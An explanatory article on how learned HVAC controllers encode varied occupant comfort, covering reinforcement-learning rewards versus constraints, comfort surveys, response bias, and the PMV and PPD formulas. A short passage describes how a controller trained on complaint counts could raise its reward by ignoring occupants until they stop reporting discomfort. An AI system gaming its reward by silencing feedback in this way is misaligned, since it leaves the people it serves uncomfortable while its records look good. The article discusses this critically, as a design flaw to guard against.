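# Encoding varied human satisfaction as constraints or rewards in learned controllers: the case of thermal comfort

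## The control problem and the ten-person office used as an example

Thermal comfort is a person's satisfaction with how warm or cool their surroundings feel. In most offices and schools, the people in a space (its occupants) share a heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) system run by a controller, so they do not each choose their own conditions. *From Data to Valves* (2026), which describes a controller for cooling valves, reports that buildings account for roughly 30% of the world's final energy use and that HVAC is the largest use within them.

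Engineers have long programmed such controllers with fixed schedules and target temperatures, and researchers now also train them. A learned controller gets its rule for acting from training on data or in simulation, usually through reinforcement learning. Training works by improving a numerical score, so someone has to express what the occupants want as a formula. The occupants want different things, and their preferences shift with the season, their clothing and their expectations. Developers who train language models on ratings from many people face a similar difficulty. Heating and cooling make a good case to study first because surveys, standards and control experiments on comfort go back decades.

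### What the controller senses and what it can change

A thermostat uses a sensor to compare the air temperature with a setpoint, the temperature someone has chosen for it to hold. When the air is colder than the setpoint, the thermostat opens a valve or starts a boiler. In large buildings, according to *From Data to Valves*, each valve usually has a feedback loop that engineers tune once, when they commission the building. These loops only react to current measurements, without using a weather forecast or the number of people in the room.

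Learned controllers work from more information. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) describes one for an office with seven zones. Every five minutes it receives the air temperature in each zone, the number of people there and whether they are sitting, standing or walking, along with the weather and the state of the equipment. It then sets one fan in each zone to off, low, medium or high. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated 192 m² house in Brussels, where a heat pump warms the floor. Every 15 minutes, the learned controllers set how hard the compressor works. They use 27 numbers, including the gap between the room temperature and each comfort limit, the time of day, and forecasts of outdoor temperature and sunshine up to 12 hours ahead.

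The forecasts matter because a heated floor responds slowly, so heating for the evening has to start well beforehand. The study's ordinary feedback controller had no forecasts, and about half of its comfort violations fell in the two hours after the comfort limits changed.

A controller can't adjust a valve or a fan to give two people in the same room different air. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) defines zoning as dividing a building into sections so that a single controller is enough to determine each section's heating and cooling needs. In its running example, a campus building, a whole office area is one zone. Sunlight by a window or a draught by a door will make some difference from desk to desk, but the controller can set only one temperature for the whole zone.

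At home, people sharing a room can argue about the temperature. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies of domestic heating, treats negotiation among cohabitants as part of thermal comfort, in tension with systems that try to personalise it. In an automated office, the control formula has to resolve these disagreements instead.

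### Learning from reward, and planning with a model

Reinforcement learning describes control as a loop. At each step, the controller receives a description of the situation, called the state, which includes temperatures, time, weather and perhaps the number of people present. It then picks an action, such as a compressor speed or a new setpoint. The building responds, and a formula that the designers wrote turns the result into a single number, the reward. The policy is the rule that the controller uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy gradually to increase the total reward.

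They have to add up over time because heating pays late. Suppose it is five in the morning, the room is at 18 °C and people arrive at eight. Running the heat pump now costs electricity and makes nobody comfortable, so the immediate reward is worse than the reward for doing nothing. The benefit comes three hours later. The controller is therefore trained to maximise a discounted sum,

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

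where *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and *γ* (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. With the 15-minute steps that Liebeskind and colleagues use, a *γ* of 0.99 leaves a reward 24 hours away worth about 38% of the same reward now. At 0.97, the lowest value they tried, it is worth about 5%, and heating a day ahead hardly pays.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that the controller maximises the reward exactly as written. A comfort preference that appears in neither the reward nor a separate requirement therefore has no influence on the policy, however strongly people hold it.

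A policy begins training with poor actions and improves by trial and error, which would make people in an occupied office uncomfortable. Researchers therefore usually train it in a simulator. One training run in the Brussels study covers 1.2 million steps, or about 34 years of building time, and takes 10 to 14 minutes on a single graphics processor. Moving a policy from the simulator to a real building is harder. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which only 11% of studies had done so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) reports a policy that learned entirely on a simulated copy of a home, then ran in the real, occupied home without further training and kept temperatures within the desired range, though only in one building over one evaluation period.

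Unlike reinforcement learning, which learns through practice, model predictive control (MPC) makes a plan at every step. It uses forecasts and a model of the building to compute the best course of action over the coming hours. It carries out only the first step of that plan, then measures again and makes a new one.

### Two ways to write comfort down

Both methods need a statement of the goal, and comfort can enter that statement in either of two forms. Let *E* be the energy the system uses over some period and *D* the discomfort over the same period. Liebeskind and colleagues measure *D* against a comfort band, the range of temperatures that counts as acceptable. One degree outside the band for one hour adds one kelvin-hour (K h) to *D*. (A kelvin, K, is a temperature difference of one degree Celsius.)

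A designer can let comfort and energy trade against each other:

minimise *E* + *w* × *D*

The weight *w* is the most energy worth using to avoid one kelvin-hour of discomfort. For a learned controller, the reward at each step is the same expression with its sign reversed: minus the energy used in that step, minus *w* times the discomfort. With this formulation, a large enough energy saving always justifies some discomfort.

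Alternatively the designer can refuse the trade:

minimise *E* subject to *D* = 0

Here comfort is a constraint, which the controller must meet however much reward it loses by doing so. The designer can state the problem without choosing a weight, although training commonly introduces one, a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it until the constraint holds. But the constraint may be impossible to meet, as in the Brussels house, where a simulated run can begin with the room already outside the comfort band and there is no cooling to lower the temperature. The designer then has to decide separately what the controller should do when it cannot meet the constraint.

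People enter both expressions only through *D*, which includes little about them. The study represents the simulated family of five in the Brussels house by the heat the household gives off and the hours they are at home, and it applies a single temperature band, centred on 22.5 °C, to all five. If one of them were cold at 22.5 °C every evening, no term in either expression would change. That is acceptable in a study comparing the two forms, but anyone who wants *D* to stand for a group must first decide how to represent its members. They could use a formula for the average person, such as the predicted mean vote (PMV), or an aggregation rule that turns several people's preferences into one decision, such as taking their mean.

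### Ten people in one room

In this example, ten occupants share an office with one temperature setpoint. They prefer 21.5, 22, 22, 22.5, 22.5, 22.5, 23, 23, 25.5 and 26 °C, and each is satisfied when the room is at most 1.5 K from their preference. The numbers are invented and simplified so that readers can check every result by hand.

| Preferred temperature (°C) | Number of occupants | Satisfied between (°C) |
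|---|---|---|
| 21.5 | 1 | 20.0 and 23.0 |
| 22 | 2 | 20.5 and 23.5 |
| 22.5 | 3 | 21.0 and 24.0 |
| 23 | 2 | 21.5 and 24.5 |
| 25.5 | 1 | 24.0 and 27.0 |
| 26 | 1 | 24.5 and 27.5 |

No single temperature satisfies all ten occupants. Each tolerates a difference of up to 1.5 K from their preferred temperature, so the occupant who prefers 21.5 °C needs the room at 23.0 °C or below, while the one who prefers 26 °C needs it at 24.5 °C or above.

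*Humans-in-the-Building* (Wang, Tang and Schenato, 2024) treats the general case, modelling each person as an ideal temperature plus or minus a tolerance. It shows that one temperature suits everybody when the highest of the lower limits is below the lowest of the upper limits. In one of its simulations, four people have ideals of 17, 18, 19.5 and 20 °C. With a tolerance of 1.5 K each, only 18.5 °C suits all four, because their ideals span exactly 3 K. In the ten-person office, everyone would need a tolerance of at least 2.25 K for any temperature to suit them all, and at 2.25 K only 23.75 °C would do so.

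No setpoint satisfies more than eight of the ten people. Any setpoint from 21.5 to 23.0 °C satisfies eight, leaving out the two who prefer 25.5 and 26 °C. Raising it to 24.0 °C satisfies one of them but no longer satisfies the three who like the room coolest. At 24.5 °C both are satisfied, but six of the other eight are not. This limit applies to each moment separately, so a controller could still run the room warmer for part of the day to satisfy different people at different times. Whether it does depends on the formula used to encode their satisfaction.

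The office's spread of 4.5 K appears realistic. Melikow (2004) states that individual differences in preferred air temperature may be as great as 10 °C, more than twice that spread. Field surveys also support it. *Revisiting individual and group differences in thermal comfort based on ASHRAE database* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2020) used 107,583 observations gathered under ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. It compared people at similar indoor temperatures within each of 25 studies and found that their votes on a seven-point scale from cold to hot mostly differed by 0.5 to 2 points.

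In their data, a change of 1.18 °C moved a woman's vote by one point on average, compared with 1.49 °C for a man, so the example's uniform tolerance of 1.5 K is assumed for convenience. The example also leaves out that real tolerances have no sharp limit and that people can put on jumpers.

Dissatisfaction in real offices also falls more heavily on some groups than others. *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort* analyses 38,851 questionnaire responses from 435 office buildings in the United States. It finds that 38% of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, compared with the 20% limit in comfort standards, and that nearly two-thirds of the dissatisfied were women. A limit on the percentage of dissatisfied people does not depend on who they are, so the invented office can be held at 22 °C all year and stay within the limit, at exactly 20%, even though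 the same two people are cold every day.

The energy term can make matters worse for them. Suppose the designer sets the comfort band 1.5 K either side of the most common preference, 22.5 °C, so that it runs from 21.0 to 24.0 °C. Wang, Tang and Schenato show that when it is colder outside than the permitted range, the lowest temperature in that range uses the least energy. In winter the controller would therefore hold 21.0 °C. That leaves four people dissatisfied, the two at the warm end and the two who prefer 23 °C, but *D* is zero, so the constraint holds and the reward contains no penalty. If the designer instead counts how many degrees the temperature is outside each person's own range, *D* can never be zero, and the constraint form has no solution.

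The designer of this office must decide which of the occupants' preferences to treat as constraints, which the controller satisfies however much energy that takes, and which to treat as rewards, which a large enough energy saving can outweigh. The designer must also decide what to do about the two people who prefer 25.5 and 26 °C, because they are too cold at every setpoint that satisfies the largest number of occupants.

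## Asking occupants, and deciding which answers count as satisfied

The designer of the invented ten-person office knows what everybody prefers. In a real office, the designer has to ask people or watch how they use thermostats and apps. Survey results depend a good deal on how the question is worded and who replies.

### Four questions about the same room

Comfort surveys ask about temperature in four ways. The wording below follows ASHRAE's thermal comfort standard, Standard 55, as amended by an addendum (ASHRAE, 2022), except for the acceptability question, which the addendum removed.

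| Question | Possible answers | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sensation | Seven points, from cold (−3) through neutral (0) to hot (+3) | How warm or cool the person feels |
| Preference | Cooler, without change, warmer | Which way the person wants the temperature to move |
| Acceptability | From very unacceptable to very acceptable | Whether the person will put up with the conditions |
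| Satisfaction | Seven points, from very dissatisfied (−3) to very satisfied (+3) | How far the conditions meet the person's wishes and expectations |

The standard now treats "acceptable" and "satisfactory" as synonyms, but the person answering may find a chilly room acceptable without being satisfied with it.

A sensation vote records only how warm or cold someone feels, so inferring satisfaction from it requires an assumption. Standard 55 counts any sensation vote from −1.5 to +1.5 as satisfied. In *Comparison of Measured and Predicted Comfort in Office Buildings*, Schiller traces this convention to Fanger's 1970 work, which also produced the PMV formula. Schiller's study, based on 2,342 visits to 304 workers in ten San Francisco Bay Area offices in 1987, found that people who voted at the extremes of the scale were not always dissatisfied.

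The convention is also unreliable in the middle of the scale. *Do people like to feel "neutral"?*, drawing on two large databases of field studies, found that many people who wanted no change felt something other than neutral. They tended to prefer feeling about a third of a point warmer than neutral when it was warm indoors, and about a third of a point cooler than neutral when it was hot outdoors. Humphreys and Hancock's similarly titled *Do People Like to Feel ‘Neutral’?* compared people's actual and desired sensations 868 times. The desired sensation was not neutral in 48% of comparisons, and some people consistently wanted to feel warmer than others did. Shahzad, Brennan and colleagues (2018), in *Does a Neutral Thermal Sensation Determine Thermal Comfort?*, quote the figure as 57%. In their own 313 responses from four Norwegian and British offices, 36% of people did not want to feel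 neutral. More than 30% of those who did feel neutral were not satisfied, although this includes people who were "slightly satisfied".

A vote of "slightly warm" can come from someone who wants the room cooler or someone who is enjoying the warmth on a cold morning. A controller that treats both votes as an error of +1 and cools the room will please the first person and annoy the second.

A preference vote avoids this problem because it is already a request. But it gives only a direction, and "warmer" could mean half a degree or three. Humphreys and Hancock asked people to rate both how they felt just now and how they would like to feel, using the sensation scale for both answers. The difference between the answers gives the size of the change. Someone who feels +1 and wants +1 has a gap of zero, while someone who feels 0 and wants +1 has a gap of one point, even though the sensation vote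 alone would be counted as perfectly comfortable. Correcting the votes this way changed Humphreys and Hancock's estimate of the best temperature for the group.

A satisfaction vote usually reflects a person's own average over months. A building manager can see from a vote of −2 that something is wrong, but not which way to turn the thermostat, so surveys add follow-up questions. Huizenga, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2006), in *Air quality and thermal comfort in office buildings*, asked dissatisfied people what bothered them in warm weather. Of those who answered, 5,546 were often too hot and 5,450 were often too cold. A controller that responded to summer dissatisfaction with more cooling would have been wrong about half the time.

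### How many buildings satisfy 80% of their occupants

Karmann, Schiavon and Arens (2018), in *Percentage of commercial buildings showing at least 80% occupant satisfied*, calculated how many buildings satisfy at least 80% of their occupants, as most comfort standards require. They used ten years of responses to a web survey by the Center for the Built Environment at the University of California, Berkeley, covering 52,980 occupants in 351 office buildings, mainly in North America. On a seven-point scale, 43% of occupants were dissatisfied with the temperature, 19% were neutral and 38% were satisfied. A 2020 review of twenty years of the same survey, quoted in officeinsight's *Research Design Connection*, found that 39% were dissatisfied.

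The share of buildings that reach the target depends on which votes count as satisfied:

| Votes counted as satisfied | Share of all occupants | Buildings with 60% satisfied | Buildings with 80% satisfied | Buildings with 90% satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 to +3 | 38% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| 0 to +3 | 57% | 47% | 8% | 1% |
| −1 to +3 | 73% | 83% | 33% or 22% | 12% |

The paper gives two figures for the share of buildings that reach 80% satisfaction when the widest range of answers, including "slightly dissatisfied", counts as satisfied. The abstract and conclusion give 33%, and the results text gives 22%. By either figure, at least about two-thirds of the buildings fall short.

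Standard 55 has used all three ranges. According to Karmann and colleagues, the 2013 edition counted votes from 0 to +3 as satisfied in long-term surveys. The 2017 edition extended the range down to −1, so "slightly dissatisfied" votes also counted as satisfied. They suggest that the committee may have wanted to convert judgements of satisfaction into judgements of acceptability. In December 2022, ASHRAE narrowed the range to +1 to +3. The American National Standards Institute says the 2023 edition is current and incorporates eleven addenda to the 2020 edition.

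The choice of which votes count as satisfied matters to a designer who writes "at least 80% satisfied" as a constraint. Across the whole survey, with the same people at the same temperatures, 38%, 57% or 73% are satisfied, depending on which votes count. If the controller can't meet the constraint, the easiest remedy is to count a wider range of votes. This uses no energy, but it doesn't make anyone more comfortable.

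Expectations also complicate comparisons between buildings. Karmann and colleagues point out that satisfaction depends on what people expect of a building, so occupants of a draughty old one may rate it more leniently. They suggest that surveys could ask about long-term acceptability instead, though that would break with decades of survey practice.

### Who answers the survey

Standard 55 divides the number of satisfied votes by the number of votes cast, so it leaves out occupants who do not reply. The average response rate was 46% in the 215 buildings that Huizenga and colleagues surveyed.

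On 31 August 2026 ASHRAE approved two addenda to the 2023 edition that bear on this. In one, ASHRAE (2026) replaces the old minimum response rate with a minimum number of replies, *n*, for a target population of *P* people:

*n* = 96 / (1 + 95/*P*)

In a very large population, 96 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate a percentage to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Smaller populations need fewer replies. A building with 100 people needs 50, and one with 1,000 needs 88. Under the old rule, the building with 1,000 people needed more than 350 replies if the surveyor contacted all of them.

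The new rule is stricter for small groups. In the ten-person office, the old rule required eight replies, or 80% of the people asked. If the controller holds 22 °C and the two cold occupants don't reply, the survey shows 100% satisfaction. The new formula gives 9.1, so all ten must reply if the designer rounds up, as ASHRAE does in its table.

But the formula accounts only for random sampling error. It works only if the people who reply resemble those who don't. In an office of 100 people, 70 might be satisfied, with 60% of them replying but only 30% of the dissatisfied. The survey would then get 51 replies, one more than the minimum, and 42 would be from satisfied people. That is 82%, which passes the 80% test, although only 70% of the office is satisfied. If dissatisfied people were more likely to reply, the survey would understate satisfaction instead. Collecting more replies would not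 correct either error if the reply rates stayed the same.

In the other addendum, ASHRAE (2026) adds a question on "thermal disposition", a person's view of whether they feel the cold or the heat more than others. Researchers already ask this in various forms, and a common wording should make their results easier to compare. ASHRAE also suggests using the answers to decide where people should sit, or who would benefit from a personal comfort system such as a heated chair or a desk fan. The question is optional, and the answers do not count towards the percentage satisfied, but they could help a designer identify people who are likely to be cold at the temperature that suits the majority.

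### What thermostats and apps record

A survey every six months is too slow for a controller that acts every 15 minutes. Thermostat changes, complaints and app votes arrive much faster and don't require anyone to organise a questionnaire.

Thermostat changes come from an unusual set of people. Of the 32,749 occupants whom Huizenga and colleagues analysed, only 3,437 had a thermostat, and 76% of those were satisfied or neutral, compared with 56% of people without one. A controller that learned from thermostat changes in these buildings would have learned from about a tenth of the occupants, a group more content than the rest. Only 44% of people with a portable heater were satisfied or neutral. They had already acted on being cold, but thermostat records would not show that they had used a heater.

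In *Genie*, Balaji, Koh and colleagues (2016) tracked occupants' feedback for 21 months in a five-storey university building in California. Genie was a web page where occupants could see their room's temperature, move the setpoint by up to 3 °F (about 1.7 K) either way and send comfort votes to the building manager. The wall thermostats still worked.

By the end, 220 people had registered for Genie. Participation fell quickly. Of the 122 users with usage logs, 24.6% visited a few times after registering and never came back, and another 30.3% stopped within two months. Only 21.3% used Genie consistently for more than six months. Of all 220 users, 106 ever sent a comfort vote and 36 of those sent exactly one, so fewer than a third voted more than once in 21 months. Most messages reported extreme discomfort, so the votes contain little information about people who were slightly too cold every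 day.

People had very different reasons for not using the controls. Some were already comfortable. Others had forgotten the web address or their password, or had stopped coming in at weekends. One person had given up on the wall thermostat: "I never thought it ever did anything." Another was freezing and did not know where the thermostat was. A third had climbed on a desk and taped a folder to the ceiling to block the cold air. A log would show only that these people made no changes, so it could not be used to tell who was contented and who was resigned.

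Some logged changes were not real either. Faulty thermostats recorded adjustments in the middle of the night, and one recorded a jump of 12 °F. In one shared office, two people with conflicting needs kept changing the setting several times a day, and an average of their changes would not describe what either of them wanted.

Some occupants may have been silent because they were comfortable. Respondents to the closing survey rated their comfort at 4.2 out of 5 with Genie and 2.9 with the thermostats alone. But Balaji and colleagues had only 32 survey respondents and nine interviews, all from one computer science building, and people who had lost interest in Genie were probably less likely to take part.

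Prompting occupants produces far more votes. In *Humans-as-a-sensor for buildings* (2020), 30 people cast 4,378 votes in two weeks, about 146 each. The researchers could match only 1,474 of these to sensors in the building, and a controller can't learn about a particular room from a vote without a location. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) collected data for four weeks and let participants keep the Apple Watches they had used. Neither study shows that ordinary office workers would keep answering for years.

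### How a controller can read silence as comfort

Comfy, a commercial app that Balaji and colleagues describe, has one button to request a warmer room and another to request a cooler one. Between presses, the software gradually relaxes the temperature setting. Comfy's own case study reports a 22% energy saving from this. Relaxing the setting is reasonable if people who don't press are comfortable, but some of the saving could come from people who are uncomfortable and have given up pressing.

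A learned controller can arrive at the same behaviour without anybody choosing it. Suppose that the designer measures discomfort by counting requests for a change. Let *d*ᵢ be the discomfort of occupant *i*, and *p*ᵢ the probability that this person reports it. On average, the controller then minimises

*E* + *w* × (*p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + … + *p*₁₀*d*₁₀)

The designer chose one weight, *w*, for everybody, but each occupant's effective weight is *w* × *p*ᵢ, which is zero for someone who has given up.

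In the ten-person office at 22 °C, the two cold occupants might report half of their cold hours in the first month and 5% of them by the sixth. The recorded discomfort falls by 90%, although they are as cold as before. A controller that keeps training on these records then receives a tenth of the earlier penalty for leaving them cold. A constraint, such as a limit of five complaints a week, also becomes easy to meet once people stop complaining. Someone who starts working from home because the office is cold sends no requests either.

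If people stop reporting discomfort because nothing happens when they do, a controller could in principle raise its long-run reward by ignoring them until they stop. The Genie study does not test this, because occupants chose the setpoints themselves. But in interviews, some occupants said they had concluded that the thermostat was useless and no longer tried it.

### A procedure for collecting votes

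1. For live control, ask the preference question, with "cooler", "without change" and "warmer" as the answers. *Spacematch* (2020) chose a three-point scale because people can answer it often with little effort. Now and then, add the pair of questions about actual and desired sensation, to learn how large a change people want.

2. Prompt people at varied times while they are in the room, and do not rely on complaints. Store "without change", "no reply" and "absent" as three different entries. Only "without change" is evidence of comfort, so a missing reply should never enter the reward as zero discomfort.

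3. For later evaluation, ask everybody the seven-point satisfaction question once in the heating season and once in the cooling season, and ask the dissatisfied whether they were too hot or too cold. Karmann and colleagues note that preference questions work badly over long periods. Count +1 to +3 as satisfied, settle this before the results come in, and publish the number of votes at each point so that others can count differently.

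4. Show what the missing replies could change. If eight of ten people reply and all eight are satisfied, the share satisfied lies somewhere between 80% and 100%.

5. For each person, record the time and place of every vote, their clothing, their recent activity and their thermal disposition. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* recorded heat and cold tolerance, location and activity over the previous ten minutes. Note too whether the person can reach a thermostat or uses a heater.

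6. Keep these records under a code that stays the same from one survey to the next. With fully anonymous replies, an office where the same two people out of ten are cold every day looks identical to one where everybody is cold one day in five.

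## Predicting comfort from room conditions: the PMV and PPD formulas

A controller that acts every few minutes can't survey the occupants each time, and the designer of a new building has no occupants to survey yet. Both can instead use a formula that predicts comfort from room conditions. The best-known formula calculates the predicted mean vote (PMV), an estimate of the average sensation vote of a large group. A second formula converts PMV into the predicted percentage of dissatisfied (PPD). The Danish engineer P. Ole Fanger published both in 1970, and the main comfort standards still use PMV.

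### The climate-chamber experiments

Fanger worked under Ralph Nevins, Press McNall and Fred Rohles at Kansas State University in 1966 and 1967, according to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2007). ASHRAE had sponsored a climate chamber there, a room where experimenters could hold the temperature and humidity steady.

*A larger statistical basis and a wider application area* (Roelofsen, Jansen and Vink, 2021) describes the experiments behind PMV. Nevins seated 720 students in a chamber, five men and five women at a time, at temperatures from 18.9 to 27.8 °C, and recorded how warm or cold they felt. McNall tested 420 students at three higher levels of activity. Fanger then repeated Nevins's experiment in Denmark with 128 students and 128 elderly people. Together they tested 1,396 people, about four-fifths of them American students.

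Some sources give 1,296 instead, which is the number of people behind PPD. Mayer's *A New Correlation Between Predicted Mean Votes (PMV) and Predicted Percentages* reprints the table of votes from which Fanger derived PPD, and its subjects add up to 1,296. The table appears to leave out McNall's 420 active students and to include 320 people whom Rohles tested at 28.9 °C and above, hotter than any of Nevins's sessions. Roelofsen and colleagues confirm that Fanger used some of Rohles's results for PPD but none for PMV.

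They also found that, at the lowest of McNall's three activity levels, Fanger seems to have used the published line relating temperature to sensation for men and left out the one for women. He had concluded that the difference between men's and women's preferred conditions was too small to matter for engineering.

### The heat balance and the six inputs

The body constantly produces heat and has to lose it at the same rate to keep a steady temperature. In a room that is slightly too cool or too warm, it restores the balance by changing its skin temperature and how much it sweats. Fanger assumed that the more the body has to adjust, the further from neutral a person feels. He measured the adjustment needed with the thermal load, *L*, which is the heat a person produces minus the heat they would lose in that room if their skin temperature and sweating stayed at comfortable levels. PMV is zero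 when *L* is zero, and a positive load means the person feels warm.

Calculating *L* takes six inputs. Four describe the room:

- air temperature, *t*ₐ
- mean radiant temperature, *t*ᵣ, which represents the warmth of the surrounding walls, windows and other surfaces
- air speed relative to the body, *v*
- the pressure of water vapour in the air, *p*ₐ, which measures humidity

The other two describe the people. Metabolic rate, *M*, is the heat the body generates per square metre of its surface. One unit, the met, equals 58.2 W/m², roughly the rate for someone sitting quietly. Clothing insulation, *I*, is measured in clo, and an indoor winter outfit is about 1 clo.

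ISO's *Moderate thermal environments* (1994), the second edition of the international standard ISO 7730, gives the full equation:

PMV = (0.303 × *e*^(−0.036*M*) + 0.028) × *L*

The table shows the parts of *L*, with values for the ten-person office at 22 °C. We assume that everyone does desk work at 1.2 met in 1 clo of clothing, with walls as warm as the air, 50% relative humidity and an air speed of 0.1 m/s. *W* is any energy that goes into mechanical work, which is zero at a desk. *L* is the first row minus all the others.

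| Part of the heat balance | Formula | Value (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the body produces | *M* − *W* | 69.8 |
| Loss as moisture passes through the skin | 0.00305 × [5733 − 6.99(*M* − *W*) − *p*ₐ] | 12.0 |
| Loss as sweat evaporates | 0.42 × [(*M* − *W*) − 58.15] | 4.9 |
| Loss through moisture in the breath | 0.000017 × *M* × (5867 − *p*ₐ) | 5.4 |
| Loss through warming the air breathed in | 0.0014 × *M* × (34 − *t*ₐ) | 1.2 |
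| Loss by radiation to surrounding surfaces | 3.96 × 10⁻⁸ × *f* × [(*t*ₛ + 273)⁴ − (*t*ᵣ + 273)⁴] | 23.2 |
| Loss by convection to the air | *f* × *h* × (*t*ₛ − *t*ₐ) | 21.3 |

The losses come to 68.0 W/m², which leaves a load of 1.8 W/m² and a PMV of about +0.1, very close to neutral.

Clothing enters the last two rows. The factor *f* is the clothed body's surface area divided by the bare body's, about 1.15 here. The surface temperature of the clothing, *t*ₛ, follows from

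*t*ₛ = 35.7 − 0.028(*M* − *W*) − *I* × (*R* + *C*)

where *I* is in m² °C/W (1 clo is 0.155), and *R* and *C* are the radiation and convection losses. The part before *I* is the skin temperature of a comfortable person, and thicker clothing makes the outer surface cooler than the skin. Since *R* and *C* themselves depend on *t*ₛ, a computer has to guess a value and refine it until both sides agree. The number *h* describes how readily moving air carries heat away. It is the larger of 2.38 × |*t*ₛ − *t*ₐ|^0.25, for still air, and 12.1 × √*v*, for a breeze.

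The factor in front of *L* converts a heat surplus in W/m² into points on the PMV scale. For desk work it is about 0.053, so a surplus of 19 W/m² raises PMV by one point. At 2.7 met, McNall's most active level, the same rise takes about 34 W/m². Fanger estimated how steeply the average vote changed with *L* near neutral at only four activity levels, then drew a curve through the four results to get this factor. The equation is therefore best supported close to PMV 0, and ISO recommends using it only between −2 and +2.

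A building's sensors supply only some of these inputs. Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues note in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (2019) that air speed, clothing and activity are often impractical to measure, so a designer usually has to assume values for them. These assumptions can greatly affect PMV. If the people in the ten-person office wore summer clothing of 0.5 clo, PMV at 22 °C would be −0.8 instead of +0.1. A controller with the wrong clothing value could heat a comfortable room or leave a cold one unheated.

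Fanger derived the PMV equation for steady conditions. The ISO standard allows its use during small fluctuations if the user averages the inputs over the previous hour. A controller that changes the temperature every 15 minutes can calculate a new PMV each time, but the experiments behind the equation don't show how people feel during a rapid change.

### From the average vote to a percentage

People in the same conditions vote differently, so an average of zero can include some who are cold and some who are hot. Fanger estimated how many with a second formula:

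PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

At PMV 0, the exponent is zero and the exponential equals 1, so PPD is 5%. The exponential falls to 0.945 at PMV 0.5, which gives a PPD of about 10%, and to 0.778 at PMV 1, which gives about 26%. At PMV 2, PPD reaches about 77%. Both powers of PMV are even, so a cool room has the same PPD as a warm room whose PMV is equally far from 0.

PPD has a minimum of 5% at PMV 0, because any departure from 0 makes the exponential smaller and the result larger. This minimum comes from the scatter in the chamber votes. When a group's average vote was neutral, about 2.5% of people still voted cool or cold and another 2.5% voted warm or hot. Fanger smoothed the results before fitting the formula, and the individual sessions were less regular. In the votes that Mayer reprints, 3.8% of the students at 24.4 °C and 5.6% of the subjects at 25.6 °C gave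 one of those four answers.

Mayer points out that Fanger inferred dissatisfaction from votes of −3, −2, +2 or +3 instead of asking people about it. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Building Physics asked directly, in draught experiments with about 100 people. In their data, Mayer found a minimum of about 15% dissatisfied, at a PMV of around 0.5. Fanger's votes give a similar curve if "slightly cool" also counts as dissatisfied. The 15% is uncertain because there were so few subjects, but it shows how much the PPD formula's 5% minimum depends on the definition of dissatisfaction.

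PPD estimates the share of people who will be dissatisfied but doesn't identify them. At 22 °C it predicts about 5%, or half a person in the ten-person office, whereas two of the invented occupants are too cold. Both can be true because PPD describes a large group. If 5% of people in general were dissatisfied at 22 °C, a random group of ten would include at least two of them about 9% of the time. But the designer can't tell from PPD whether this office is such a group, and raising the estimate to 20% wouldn't show which two people were cold.

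The data also don't show whether the same people would be dissatisfied again. Each temperature was tested with 80 American students, which implies that each student sat at only one temperature. Their votes vary partly because some people always prefer more warmth and partly because anyone can feel colder on one day than another, and PPD can't separate these two causes.

### How standards turned the curve into limits

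The 1994 edition of ISO 7730 states that individual differences make it impossible to satisfy everybody. It recommends conditions that the formulas predict 90% of occupants will find acceptable, and a separate draught limit meant to leave 85% unbothered by draughts.

*A data-driven approach to defining acceptable temperature ranges in buildings* (Li, Parkinson and colleagues, 2019) summarises the three categories in the 2005 edition. The temperatures are for a typical office in summer.

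| Category | PMV range | PPD limit | Summer temperature range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 to +0.2 | 6% | 23.5 to 25.5 °C |
| B | −0.5 to +0.5 | 10% | 23.0 to 26.0 °C |
| C | −0.7 to +0.7 | 15% | 22.0 to 27.0 °C |

These temperatures are based on assumed values of 0.5 clo, 1.2 met and 60% relative humidity. A building manager could program them into a thermostat without calculating a PMV, but would still be relying on those assumptions.

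ASHRAE's Standard 55 uses a single PMV band, from −0.5 to +0.5, and aims for 80% of people to find the conditions acceptable. Li and colleagues explain that PPD is about 10% at the edges of the band, and that the standard allows for another 10% who are uncomfortable for local reasons, such as a draught on the neck or a cold floor. If whole-body discomfort were the only concern, a 20% limit on PPD would permit a PMV of up to about 0.84.

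The second 10% is an assumption. Adding it to the first also assumes that the two groups don't overlap, but someone who feels cold all over may well notice a draught too. Any overlap would bring the total below 20%. The familiar 80% target therefore comes from one point on Fanger's curve and a round-number allowance.

ASHRAE and ISO have since treated PPD differently. Cheung and colleagues report that ASHRAE removed PPD from the 2017 edition of Standard 55 because field studies had found it only weakly related to people's actual dissatisfaction. ASHRAE kept the PMV band from −0.5 to +0.5, although that band had come from the PPD curve.

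*Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (September 2025), the fourth edition of ISO 7730, keeps PPD. It corrects the calculation program and drops the old tables of PMV values. It also drops the passages on long-term evaluation, adaptation and diversity, which moved to a separate guidance document, ISO/TR 23663, according to the tracked changes in the final draft. The introduction refers readers to that document for ethnic, national and geographical differences, and to another standard, ISO 28803, for people with disabilities. The categories are now examples in an informative annex. The formulas alone predict an average person's response and the percentage dissatisfied, but not how people differ.

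### How well PMV predicts votes in real buildings

Cheung and colleagues tested PMV on the ASHRAE database of field studies, which had 56,771 sensation votes with enough measurements to calculate it. After they rounded each PMV and each vote to the nearest of the seven answers, the two matched 34% of the time. On average, PMV was wrong by 1.02 points, about the distance from "neutral" to "slightly warm", and it explained only 8% of the variation between votes (R² = 0.08).

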